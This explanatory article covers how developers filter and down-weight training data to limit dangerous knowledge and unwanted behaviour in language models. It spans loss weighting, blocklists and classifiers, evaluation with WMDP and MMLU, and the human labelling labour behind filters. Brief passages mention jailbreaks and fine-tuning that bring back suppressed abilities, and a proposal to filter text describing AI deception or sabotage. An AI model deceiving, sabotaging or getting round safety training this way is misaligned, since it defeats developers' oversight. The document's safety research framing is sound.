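# Filtering and down-weighting training data to shape language model behaviour

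## What filtering and down-weighting do to training

Data filtering removes selected text from a language model's training data. Down-weighting, or deprioritisation, keeps the text but reduces its influence. Developers use both for routine reasons, such as clearing out spam and badly scanned pages. Some also use them for safety, for example to keep a model from learning how to make a virus more transmissible, or to give it fewer examples of abuse to imitate. Both methods act on text before the model learns from it, whereas most other safety methods try to correct the model afterwards.

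### The stages of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The higher the probability the model gave that token, the smaller the penalty, called the loss. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss, and repeats this over a huge body of text called the corpus. The model learns chemistry or courtesy only because they make some of that text easier to predict.

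Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The Olmo 3 models are a useful example because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents. The last stage was post-training, which shapes how the model responds. It started with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.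 For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

Mid-training is the most loosely defined of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, usually with less data than the former and more than the latter. According to Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, developers commonly sample low-quality text less and knowledge-dense text more in this phase; Apple, for example, down-weighted poor web pages and up-weighted code and mathematics in a late stage of one trillion tokens. This matters for safety because, if developers filter only the pretraining data, a model could still learn the removed knowledge from a small, knowledge-dense dataset used later. O'Brien,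 Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore filtered the data for both stages when they tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of their models.

### The weighted loss

One formula covers most of what a developer can do to the data:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ × (−log p(token t of document i, given the tokens before it))

The inner sum runs over the tokens of a document and the outer sum over the documents. In ordinary training, every w and every m equals 1. Setting w = 0 removes a document from training, and a value between 0 and 1 down-weights it. Setting m = 0 for a token excludes the model's prediction of that token from training, while the rest of the document counts as usual.

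Suppose the corpus holds three documents of three tokens each: a recipe (A), a football report (B) and a laboratory protocol for growing a virus (C). Using base-2 logarithms, a token has a loss of 1 if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 at 1/4 and a loss of 3 at 1/8. If the tokens in A have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, the document's total loss is 4. If those in B have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, its total is 5, and if those in C have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, its total is 8.

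| Treatment of C | Loss from A | Loss from B | Loss from C | Total L | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it (w = 1) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 47% |
| Ignore its second token (m = 0 there) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| Down-weight it (w = 0.25) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Delete it (w = 0) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0% |

The weight w multiplies a document's push on the parameters just as it multiplies the document's loss. The smaller total losses do not mean the model is better. At w = 0.25, the protocol still pushes the model towards predicting protocols, but only a quarter as hard, and at w = 0 it does not push at all. Masking one token stops the model from being trained to predict it, but the model still reads that token when it predicts the third one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this version alongside a stricter one that also replaces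 the unwanted token with a placeholder.

Instead of weighting a document's loss, a developer can change how often the document appears in training. Showing it in one pass out of four has, on average, the same effect as multiplying its loss by 0.25. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) describe data selection as a utility function that scores each document and a selection rule that turns the score into a count. The count is 0 for a document that is filtered out, 1 for one that stays and more for one that the developer repeats.

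Large training runs routinely use such weights. Reflection describes the data mixture for its open-weight model Beam (one whose parameters anyone can download) in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). During pretraining, Beam made an average of 2.32 passes over the code in its corpus, 1.51 over English web pages and 0.71 over web pages in other languages. The average for the whole corpus was 1.73, so a typical non-English page counted about 40% as much as a typical document in the corpus. When the token budget is fixed, only these relative weights matter, and reducing one category's share increases the share left for the others.

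Giving a document zero weight may not remove its subject from training, because other documents can contain pieces of it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, was trained on English documents with only occasional bits of French, yet researchers could get it to produce basic French. In the example, if the football report quoted a line of the virus protocol, deleting C would leave that line in the training data.

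### Three aims

Developers alter training data to improve quality in general, reduce a model's dangerous knowledge, or improve its conduct. The last two are the subject here, but quality filtering accounts for most of the data removed. After removing duplicates, Reflection had about 52.7 trillion tokens of web text in its English and technical categories, and its quality filters cut this to 9.7 trillion. By comparison, the stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' two safety filters removed 8.42% of pretraining documents.

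Filtering for quality can make training data less safe. A careful virology paper is excellent text by most standards, so a quality filter will tend to keep it and may even repeat it. Rathi and Radford saw a similar effect when they set out to remove medical knowledge. Models trained on an ordinary web corpus did poorly on medical tests, even at the largest size tried, so Rathi and Radford switched to a version of the corpus selected for educational value to have enough medical ability to remove.

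Filtering can target what a model knows, with success measured by wrong answers to certain questions, or how it tends to behave. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reasoned that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them, so they built a safety classifier as part of a framework for training safer models from the start. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic focused on weapons knowledge, but also suggested filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage and documents that encourage it to. They did not test this, but suggested it might make a model both less able and less inclined to misbehave.

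The practice began with blocklists. In 2019 the Google researchers who built the web corpus C4 dropped every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. Blocklists take little compute but don't account for context, and developers increasingly turned to classifiers, models that score how likely a text is to belong to the unwanted category. By 2025 several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text out of pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Their study and Anthropic's, both from August 2025, gave these details for weapons-related knowledge. In October 2026 Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues called pretraining filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

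### Judging data and judging outputs

In filtering at this scale, people decide what to remove and check samples, and software applies their judgement to text that no one will read. Reflection started from 245 billion raw web pages. Its software proposed simple removal rules and ranked them. Before choosing a rule, the team looked at the documents that each leading rule would remove and keep, and sometimes passed over the top-ranked one. The safety studies divide the work similarly. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on examples that experts had labelled, and Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their classifier had flagged to check whether these were the kind they meant to remove. Because the software applies a few human judgements to the whole corpus, it also spreads any mistake in them, such as a slightly wrong definition of "dangerous".

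In post-training, a person, or a model standing in for one, ranks or scores the model's answers rather than its training text, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. This can teach the model to help with one request and refuse another that draws on the same facts, which deleting text cannot do. Post-training is also much quicker to revise, because changing a pretraining filter means pretraining again, which for Olmo 3 would take weeks rather than days. Its weakness, Rathi and Radford argue, is that it mostly brings out abilities the model already has. An ability the model has only learned not to show may come back under a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the training) or after further fine-tuning.

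In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected to filtering because users could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, and because most people who use a model have no say in its pretraining data. They favoured unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. The second objection still holds, since only whoever pretrains a model can filter its corpus. The first depends on how much fine-tuning is needed to restore the knowledge, which experiments can measure for both filtering and unlearning.

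### How researchers test a filter

Filtering experiments divide what a model can do into a forget domain, the subject that the filter should remove, and a retain domain, where performance should stay intact. Maiwald and colleagues count a filter as successful to the extent that it lowers performance on the forget domain without lowering it on the retain domain. They studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose, with viral proteins as the forget domain and all other proteins as the retain domain. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. They watched biology closely because it was the related subject most likely to lose performance.

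To measure a filter's effect, researchers train two models that differ only in whether the training data was filtered, keeping the architecture and number of tokens the same. Maiwald and colleagues describe a case that lacked this comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. Other researchers later improved some of the model's abilities by fine-tuning it on such genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2, nobody can measure how much the filter had weakened those abilities.

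Filtering shrinks a corpus, so researchers have to compensate to keep token counts equal. Otherwise, a lower score might simply reflect less training. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so that the filtered set had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text for the filtered models until they too had trained on 550 billion tokens. The match is never perfect, because the text used to fill the gap also changes the mixture. In one version of their mid-training data, O'Brien and colleagues filled it with documents that a keyword list had flagged but the classifier had passed, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. A larger limitation is that every comparison requires pretraining at least twice, so researchers work with small models. Those of O'Brien and colleagues had 6.9 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion and uses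 about 23 billion for any one token.

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version Li and colleagues published has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down into roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, such as the laboratory methods for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. They leave out the hazardous information itself so that the test can be public without serving as a manual. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because it may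 know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. Random guessing scores 25%, so Chen and colleagues measured accuracy relative to that baseline. Their filter lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, or from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. They report this as a 33% reduction, which is correct but gives a different impression from a drop of about three percentage points. The biology questions also have a shortcut, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and also ran a version that never presents the options together.

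The standard test for the retain domain is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed to measure what models learn in pretraining (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with an estimated 89.8% for experts. Several of the 32-billion-parameter models that Ettinger and colleagues compared in 2025 scored between 86% and 90%, so MMLU no longer distinguishes well between strong models. It can still serve as a retain test, which only has to show whether a filter has done damage.

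An average over 57 subjects can hide harm in the few closest to the forget domain, so researchers split it. O'Brien and colleagues reported school and college biology separately from 53 unrelated subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because those two subjects overlap too much with WMDP. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medical knowledge, so they counted virology and medical genetics as part of the forget domain.

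## Human work in defining and labelling what should go

Before software can filter a corpus, people have to define the unwanted text, label examples of it, settle their disagreements and read samples of the result. Subject experts, contract workers and researchers share this work, and who does what depends mostly on the kind of text. Recognising a risky virology protocol takes a virologist, while OpenAI had low-paid contractors label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

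### Writing the definition

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of what to remove from the biology part of WMDP, whose expert authors had sorted dangerous knowledge into six topics. These include dual-use virology and research on viral vectors, which are viruses altered to carry genes into cells. But a list of topics is not enough to determine which documents to remove. For example, one WMDP question asks which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and a doctor developing a gene therapy also needs the answer.

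To make the topics searchable by software, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract key terms from 24,453 documents that WMDP's creators had collected as examples of text to forget. The resulting blocklist included common words such as "pathogen", so the filter flagged a document only if it contained at least two listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing harmless biology text rather than risk leaving dangerous text in.

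Chen and colleagues at Anthropic worked from a constitution, a written description of the weapons-related content to catch, and compiled a separate list of names that called for extra caution. They gave the constitution to a large model as instructions and fine-tuned a small model on labelled examples. The large model did slightly better on their test documents, but adding its judgement to the small model's made the finished filter worse. One possible reason is that the model-written test documents differed from real web pages. Chen and colleagues also suspected that some nuances of harm are easier to convey through examples than through instructions.

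For some subjects, it is unclear whether removal helps. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of misinformation. Training on false claims may help a model recognise and criticise them, so a developer might have to train several versions with different amounts of misinformation before deciding what to exclude.

Even definitions that seem clear run into borderline cases. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a case from March 2022, in which a Kenyan contractor labelling text for OpenAI read an explicit story that began with a rape but later became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, and the document that contains her question records no answer. Without a written ruling that covers such passages, each labeller has to guess how to label them, and the classifier learns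 from those guesses.

### Labelling examples and settling disagreements

A filter for general quality can work with few human labels. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, annotators marked 2,520 documents as high or low quality. A simple classifier using statistics about characters, words and sentences reached 96% accuracy on documents held back for validation. Word counts are much less useful for detecting abuse or weapons knowledge, and safety projects have used more examples. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a data-labelling company based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 labelled documents.

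About three dozen Sama workers labelled OpenAI's passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were junior labellers, called agents, and more senior quality analysts checked their work. A second reader can catch careless mistakes and a better rule can fix a gap in the definition, but some disagreements remain because people differ in what they find toxic.

Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic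 and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

The usual way to settle such differences is a majority vote, which can widen them. Suppose that 40% of one group and 70% of another would call a certain comment toxic. A panel of three people from the first group will label it toxic 35% of the time, and a panel of three from the second group 78% of the time. The vote has widened the gap between the groups from 30 points to 43. Anyone who sees only the final labels also cannot tell that people disagreed. If the developer keeps every individual rating, it can find the documents the annotators disagreed on and decide separately what to do with them.

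Companies seem to be paying more attention to who their annotators are. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, cites surveys and interviews in which practitioners were increasingly aware that annotator diversity matters. A more varied panel changes which view gets the most votes, but someone still has to decide whose judgement of toxicity the filter should be based on.

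Wrong labels carry through to the filter. Rathi and Radford started with a classifier that was 89% accurate, judged against token labels that an interpretability tool had produced, and flipped a share r of its labels at random. The resulting error rate is:

error = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r

The error rises from 11% with no labels flipped to about 19% with one in ten flipped. Filtering became substantially worse as the noise grew. In the same study, classifiers trained to judge single tokens generalised well from low-quality labels, but those that judged whole documents did not. However, the labels were flipped at random. Disagreement that stems from annotators' backgrounds is concentrated in particular kinds of text, so a classifier can learn it as if it were part of the definition.

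### How much people can read

Marin, an open project to build language models, has a corpus of 18.71 billion documents. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take about 156 million hours, or 78,000 working years of 2,000 hours. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, this would cost nearly $2 billion. Raw collections are even larger. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents for Olmo 3 and had 38.7 billion left after simple rules removed pages that were, for example, very short, very long or repetitive.

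Thirty seconds is also optimistic. Three of OpenAI's contractors told Perrigo that they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, which would allow nearly eight minutes each.

| Task | Documents | Hours at 30 seconds each | Hours at 200 per nine-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all of Marin's corpus | 18.71 billion | 156 million | 842 million |
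| Label as many examples as *PLLuM* | 2,520 | 21 | 113 |
| Measure precision to within 3 points | 1,070 | 9 | 48 |
| Look for missed documents | 30,000 | 250 | 1,350 |

Checking takes much less time because the accuracy of an estimate from a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. To estimate precision, the share of flagged documents that are truly unwanted, a team reads n flagged documents chosen at random. If the true share is p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is largest when p is 0.5, where a margin of 0.03 requires about 1,070 documents. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

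An audit of about a thousand documents can show that most of a classifier's severe ratings are wrong. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over text from Olmo 3's corpus, and it rated 4.7% of the documents harmful, not counting duplicates. The paper then had 975 documents with the most severe rating annotated again. The second annotation confirmed only 2.7% as severe, with a margin of about one percentage point, and found 61% to be benign. Typical mistakes included spam, source code, domain registration records and chemical safety data sheets. Of the documents one step below the top rating, 98% received a lower score the second time. Deleting every document with a high score would have removed a lot of harmless text.

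That audit covered only flagged documents. Finding what a filter missed is harder, because unwanted text is rare among the documents that pass. Suppose a team reads 30,000 randomly chosen passing documents and finds no unwanted text. If a share m of the passing documents were unwanted, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)^30,000. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/30,000, or 0.01%, so the team can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than that.

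In a corpus of Marin's size, 0.01% is still almost 1.9 million documents. If the filter had correctly removed two million unwanted documents, and the team read 30,000 documents without finding a miss, the filter's recall (the share of all unwanted text that it caught) could still be anywhere between about 52% and 100%.

Starting from documents that ought to be in the category is more efficient. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a language model, used this approach to check for useful factual pages that the filters had wrongly discarded. It took useful pages from the top five results of web searches and looked for them in the raw corpus and the final selection. The final selection held 35% of the pages, the filters had discarded 24%, and the other 41% had never been in the raw corpus. The filters had therefore discarded about two in five of the pages they could have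 kept. To test a safety filter the same way, experts could list papers that it should catch and check which ones got through, although the result would apply only to the kinds of paper they thought to list.

### Pay and harm in data work

Perrigo's account of the OpenAI project remains unusually detailed because it draws on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama passages to label, including graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture, so that it could train a detector of toxic text. OpenAI later built the detector into ChatGPT to check the chatbot's answers, and confirmed that the work had also helped remove toxic text from training data.

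Agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material. After tax they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while quality analysts could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama six to nine times what the workers took home.

All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. All four had a right to counselling but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions.

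The companies disputed parts of this. Sama said workers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax and could see licensed therapists individually and in groups. It also said the $12.50 rate had to cover overheads and supervisors as well. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content.

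Sama ended the contracts eight months early because, it said, OpenAI had asked it to collect images for a separate pilot, some of them in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. Sama's managers had given employees a different reason, blaming an earlier TIME investigation into the company's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

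Much of what has been published since is about people who moderated Facebook posts. Moderation is a different job from labelling training data, but it involves similar material and sometimes the same firms. According to ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts*, Sama's staff did both for Meta, Facebook's owner. In 2024, ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reported that moderators had told the Associated Press they watched horrific content eight hours a day and earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month. Facebook and Sama defended their practices.

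The main lawsuit, which combines petitions filed in 2022 and 2023, has moved slowly. In it, 187 former moderators accuse the companies of forced labour, unlawful dismissal and harm to their mental health. Meta argued that it had not employed them and that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, a timeline of the dispute, records that the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge ordered witnesses for Meta and Sama to appear for cross-examination. The court had not yet decided whether the accusations were true.

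In the same month, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November TIME (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating and had cited the lawsuits. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, has called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, the organisation objects that workers have to pursue the contractor while the company that benefits from their work distances itself. The liquidation makes that complaint more pressing because workers may soon have no contractor to pursue.

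Conditions for people who label data for AI appear to have changed little. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia in Nairobi, who had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for a data-labelling company and then worked a second job writing messages as the person behind AI sex chatbots. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns against strict non-disclosure agreements and for better pay and mental health care for workers who often earn a few dollars a day.

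Surveys show that many people accept such terms because they need the money. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), 83% of the workers who answered gave financial necessity as their main reason for working on data platforms, and three in four needed the income to pay their bills. Sixty percent held a science or technical degree. These workers did all kinds of data work, though, so the figures describe the labour market rather than the effects of reading abusive text. The interviews and lawsuits describe those effects, but they come from people who chose to speak out or sue, so they cannot show how common the harm is.

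*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* describes company teams that tried to improve annotators' working conditions by revising pay, offering mental health support and making it easier to reach the engineers who use their labels. Easier access to engineers would improve the labels as well as the job. For example, the contractor who asked OpenAI about the ambiguous story needed someone to answer her.

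### How far models now replace human labels

Models have taken over much of the labelling. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a large model labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the developers used these to train smaller classifiers. Labelling 300,000 documents would take one person almost seven working years at 200 documents a shift. Rathi and Radford used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to label documents for their document-level classifier. Using models for this work saves money and spares people from reading the worst material.

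Developers have also started using models to check the data. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small mathematics model whose developers drew random samples from each source in their corpus and had a language model give every document a verdict with a written justification. For questions with a reference answer, they also had the answer worked out again independently and compared the two. This suits mathematics because its questions usually have a correct answer. There is no such answer to whether a paragraph about viral vectors is too dangerous to keep, and a second model may simply make the same judgement as the first.

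This makes accuracy figures easy to misread. Rathi and Radford's document classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94 on test documents (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Claude labelled the documents, so the score measures how well the classifier reproduced Claude's labels. If Claude had consistently misapplied the definition, a classifier that copied the error would have scored just as well.

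Labelling a sample by hand can expose that kind of error with modest effort. If experts label about 1,070 documents without seeing the model's labels, they can estimate, to within three percentage points, how often the model agrees with them. Based on the table above, this takes between 9 and 48 hours, although technical papers would take longer. People still have to write the definition, rule on borderline cases and decide how much harmless text they are willing to lose. In O'Brien and colleagues' project, for example, a model produced the blocklist and labelled the general text, while experts chose the topics and labelled the biology documents, where a mistake would matter most.

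### Compared with the labour of post-training

For post-training, annotators write example answers, which takes longer than marking a passage as toxic, and compare answers that models have produced. Developers seldom publish how many hours this takes, but two older papers give the amount of data collected. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 prompts for which the contractors ranked several answers. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning and more than 1.4 million comparisons collected by Meta.

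If each of Meta's comparisons took three minutes, they would add up to about 70,000 hours, or 35 working years. OpenAI told Perrigo that its contracts with Sama were worth about $150,000, which at $12.50 an hour would buy 12,000 hours, or six working years. The three minutes is a guess, and these rough figures cover different companies and purposes, but they suggest that labelling for a filter can take much less human time than collecting a large set of preference ratings. Models can now supply many labels of both kinds, so the old counts are a poor guide to the hours people spend today.

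Spending on data suppliers does not measure those hours either. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which had supplied training data to Google, OpenAI and Meta. The money bought a stake in the company and the services of its chief executive, so the sum does not show how many labels were produced.

Filter labels also stay useful for longer than preference ratings. A toxic passage is still toxic when the developer trains its next model, so the same examples can train another filter until the definition of toxicity changes. Preference ratings compare answers from particular models and become less useful as those models improve, which is why Meta collected them in weekly batches while developing Llama 2.

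The same labels can serve both kinds of work. OpenAI used labels from Sama both to check ChatGPT's answers and to help clean training data, and BlueDot Impact notes that developers can use a labelled set of harmful inputs to teach a model to refuse related requests. A company that already pays people to label abuse for one purpose may need few extra hours of labelling for the other.

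## Finding unwanted text with classifiers and thresholds

A filter gives each document a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The score can be a count of listed words or a large model's judgement of the whole page. Methods that use more of the text need more compute, so developers often don't use the most accurate one.

### Matching and counting words

A blocklist checks only whether certain strings appear in a document, so it takes the least compute of any method and is the easiest to inspect. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) reports that blocklists miss harmful pages that avoid the listed words and flag academic or critical pages that use them.

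O'Brien and colleagues tried to limit the second problem by keeping a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers came from dangerous papers. The remaining 6,178 terms still included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In a test on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the list flagged 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. Adding web pages to the test lowered the share of flagged documents that were dangerous to 44%. The list had already flagged all of those web pages, so the test could not measure how many dangerous pages the list would miss on the web.

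Word lists work best when the unwanted text has a distinctive vocabulary. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, estimated how much toxic text different web corpora contain. Toxic sexual content made up 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl, a raw collection, and 0.5% in C4, whose builders filtered pages with a list of obscene words. Pages promoting illegal activities were almost as common in C4 (0.7%) as in Common Crawl (0.8%). C4 went through other filters too, so the whole difference in sexual content can't be attributed to the word list, but the list clearly did little to remove pages promoting illegal activities.

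Broad keyword lists also flag a lot of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used keywords and simple rules to find text about AI, accepting false positives to avoid misses, and flagged 9.3% of its pretraining data. This suited an experiment on how such text affects a model, but the paper describes the approach as probably unsuitable for production.

A bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each word. The usual program, fastText, assigns every word a list of numbers, averages these lists over the document and turns the average into a score. *FLUX* (2026), a project to select good web text, trained its version on 200,000 documents and also counted pairs of adjacent words. This captures "not safe" as a unit but loses the order of words in longer phrases. A page that recommends extreme dieting and one that warns against it use mostly the same words, so they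 may get similar scores.

### Taking in context

A small language model processes words in order. Rathi and Radford note that whether "virus" refers to biology or to computer security depends on its context. The model can use the words on both sides to distinguish the two meanings. Developers fine-tune it on labelled documents until it outputs a useful score.

Fine-tuning matters more than the choice of model. Mendu and colleagues tried HateBERT, a small model made for detecting abusive language, on web pages covering five kinds of harm. It found 29% of the toxic pages. After they fine-tuned it on their own examples, it found 78%, and the best of the other small models they fine-tuned found 81%. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, had labelled both the training and the test pages, so these figures measure how closely the small models matched GPT-4o's labels.

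A small model does badly on kinds of text missing from its training examples. O'Brien and colleagues' expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so they had another model rewrite papers as lectures and exams, and added labelled web pages. Small models can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, a harmless document of ten chunks would have an almost 10% chance of being flagged.

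A large model can use the definition as instructions, so it needs no labelled training set. Mendu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to distinguish discussing a harm from promoting it. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Many of its mistakes involved news reports that quoted hateful statements without endorsing them. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages, its smaller Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt on GPT-4o. These results suggest that a developer who changes the model has to test the prompt again.

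The main obstacle is the compute that filtering requires. By the usual estimate, which O'Brien and colleagues also use, a model performs about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads and six for each token it trains on. If a filter model reads every training token once and is as large as the model being trained, it adds about a third to the compute used for training. A filter model one hundredth that size adds about 0.3%.

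### Using a model's predictions as the score

The next two methods don't ask a model for a verdict. They use the probabilities it assigns to text.

One compares the losses of two models. The developer trains a second model on harmful documents and calculates:

score = loss of the general model − loss of the specialised model

If the specialised model predicts a document much better than the general one does, the document probably resembles the harmful examples. The subtraction is needed because both models easily predict some text, such as a standard copyright notice. The idea comes from *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), which used a similar difference to pick useful training examples and skip those that were noisy or already learned. One drawback of using it as a safety filter is that two models have to process every document. It may also flag harmless documents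 that resemble the harmful ones only in style, since a model trained on virology papers would probably get better at predicting harmless biology papers too.

Ngo and colleagues at Cohere needed only one model. They wrote trigger phrases, which are short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a claim that left-wing activists hate white people. They placed each phrase after the opening of a document and measured the probability that a model with 1.5 billion parameters assigned to it. If a racist phrase is a likely continuation, the document probably expresses similar views. A developer only has to write a new phrase to target a different view.

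Eleven colleagues then labelled a sample. Of the documents with scores in the top tenth, 9.4% were harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. By these figures, the top tenth contained about 61% of all harmful documents. However, 83% of the top tenth was ordinary harmless text, and another 6% discussed or opposed hateful views. A trigger phrase also flagged a newspaper's rules for reader comments, which asked readers to avoid hateful material.

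The method also covers only the start of each page, and smaller models with 128 and 355 million parameters did not reliably find the right text. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, possibly because the corpus contained so much news.

For the final filter, Ngo and colleagues first applied a blocklist and then removed every document that scored above −4.0 for any phrase, which shrank the corpus by 3.7%. They trained models on the result and scored the toxicity of the worst outputs from 0 to 1. The score was 0.93 without filtering, 0.88 with the blocklist alone and 0.78 with both filters. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, the three models scored 68%, 62% and 68% respectively. Oddly, removing more text restored the accuracy lost with the blocklist alone. Ngo and colleagues took this as a sign of a better corpus, though chance differences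 between training runs could also explain some of it.

### Different methods find different text

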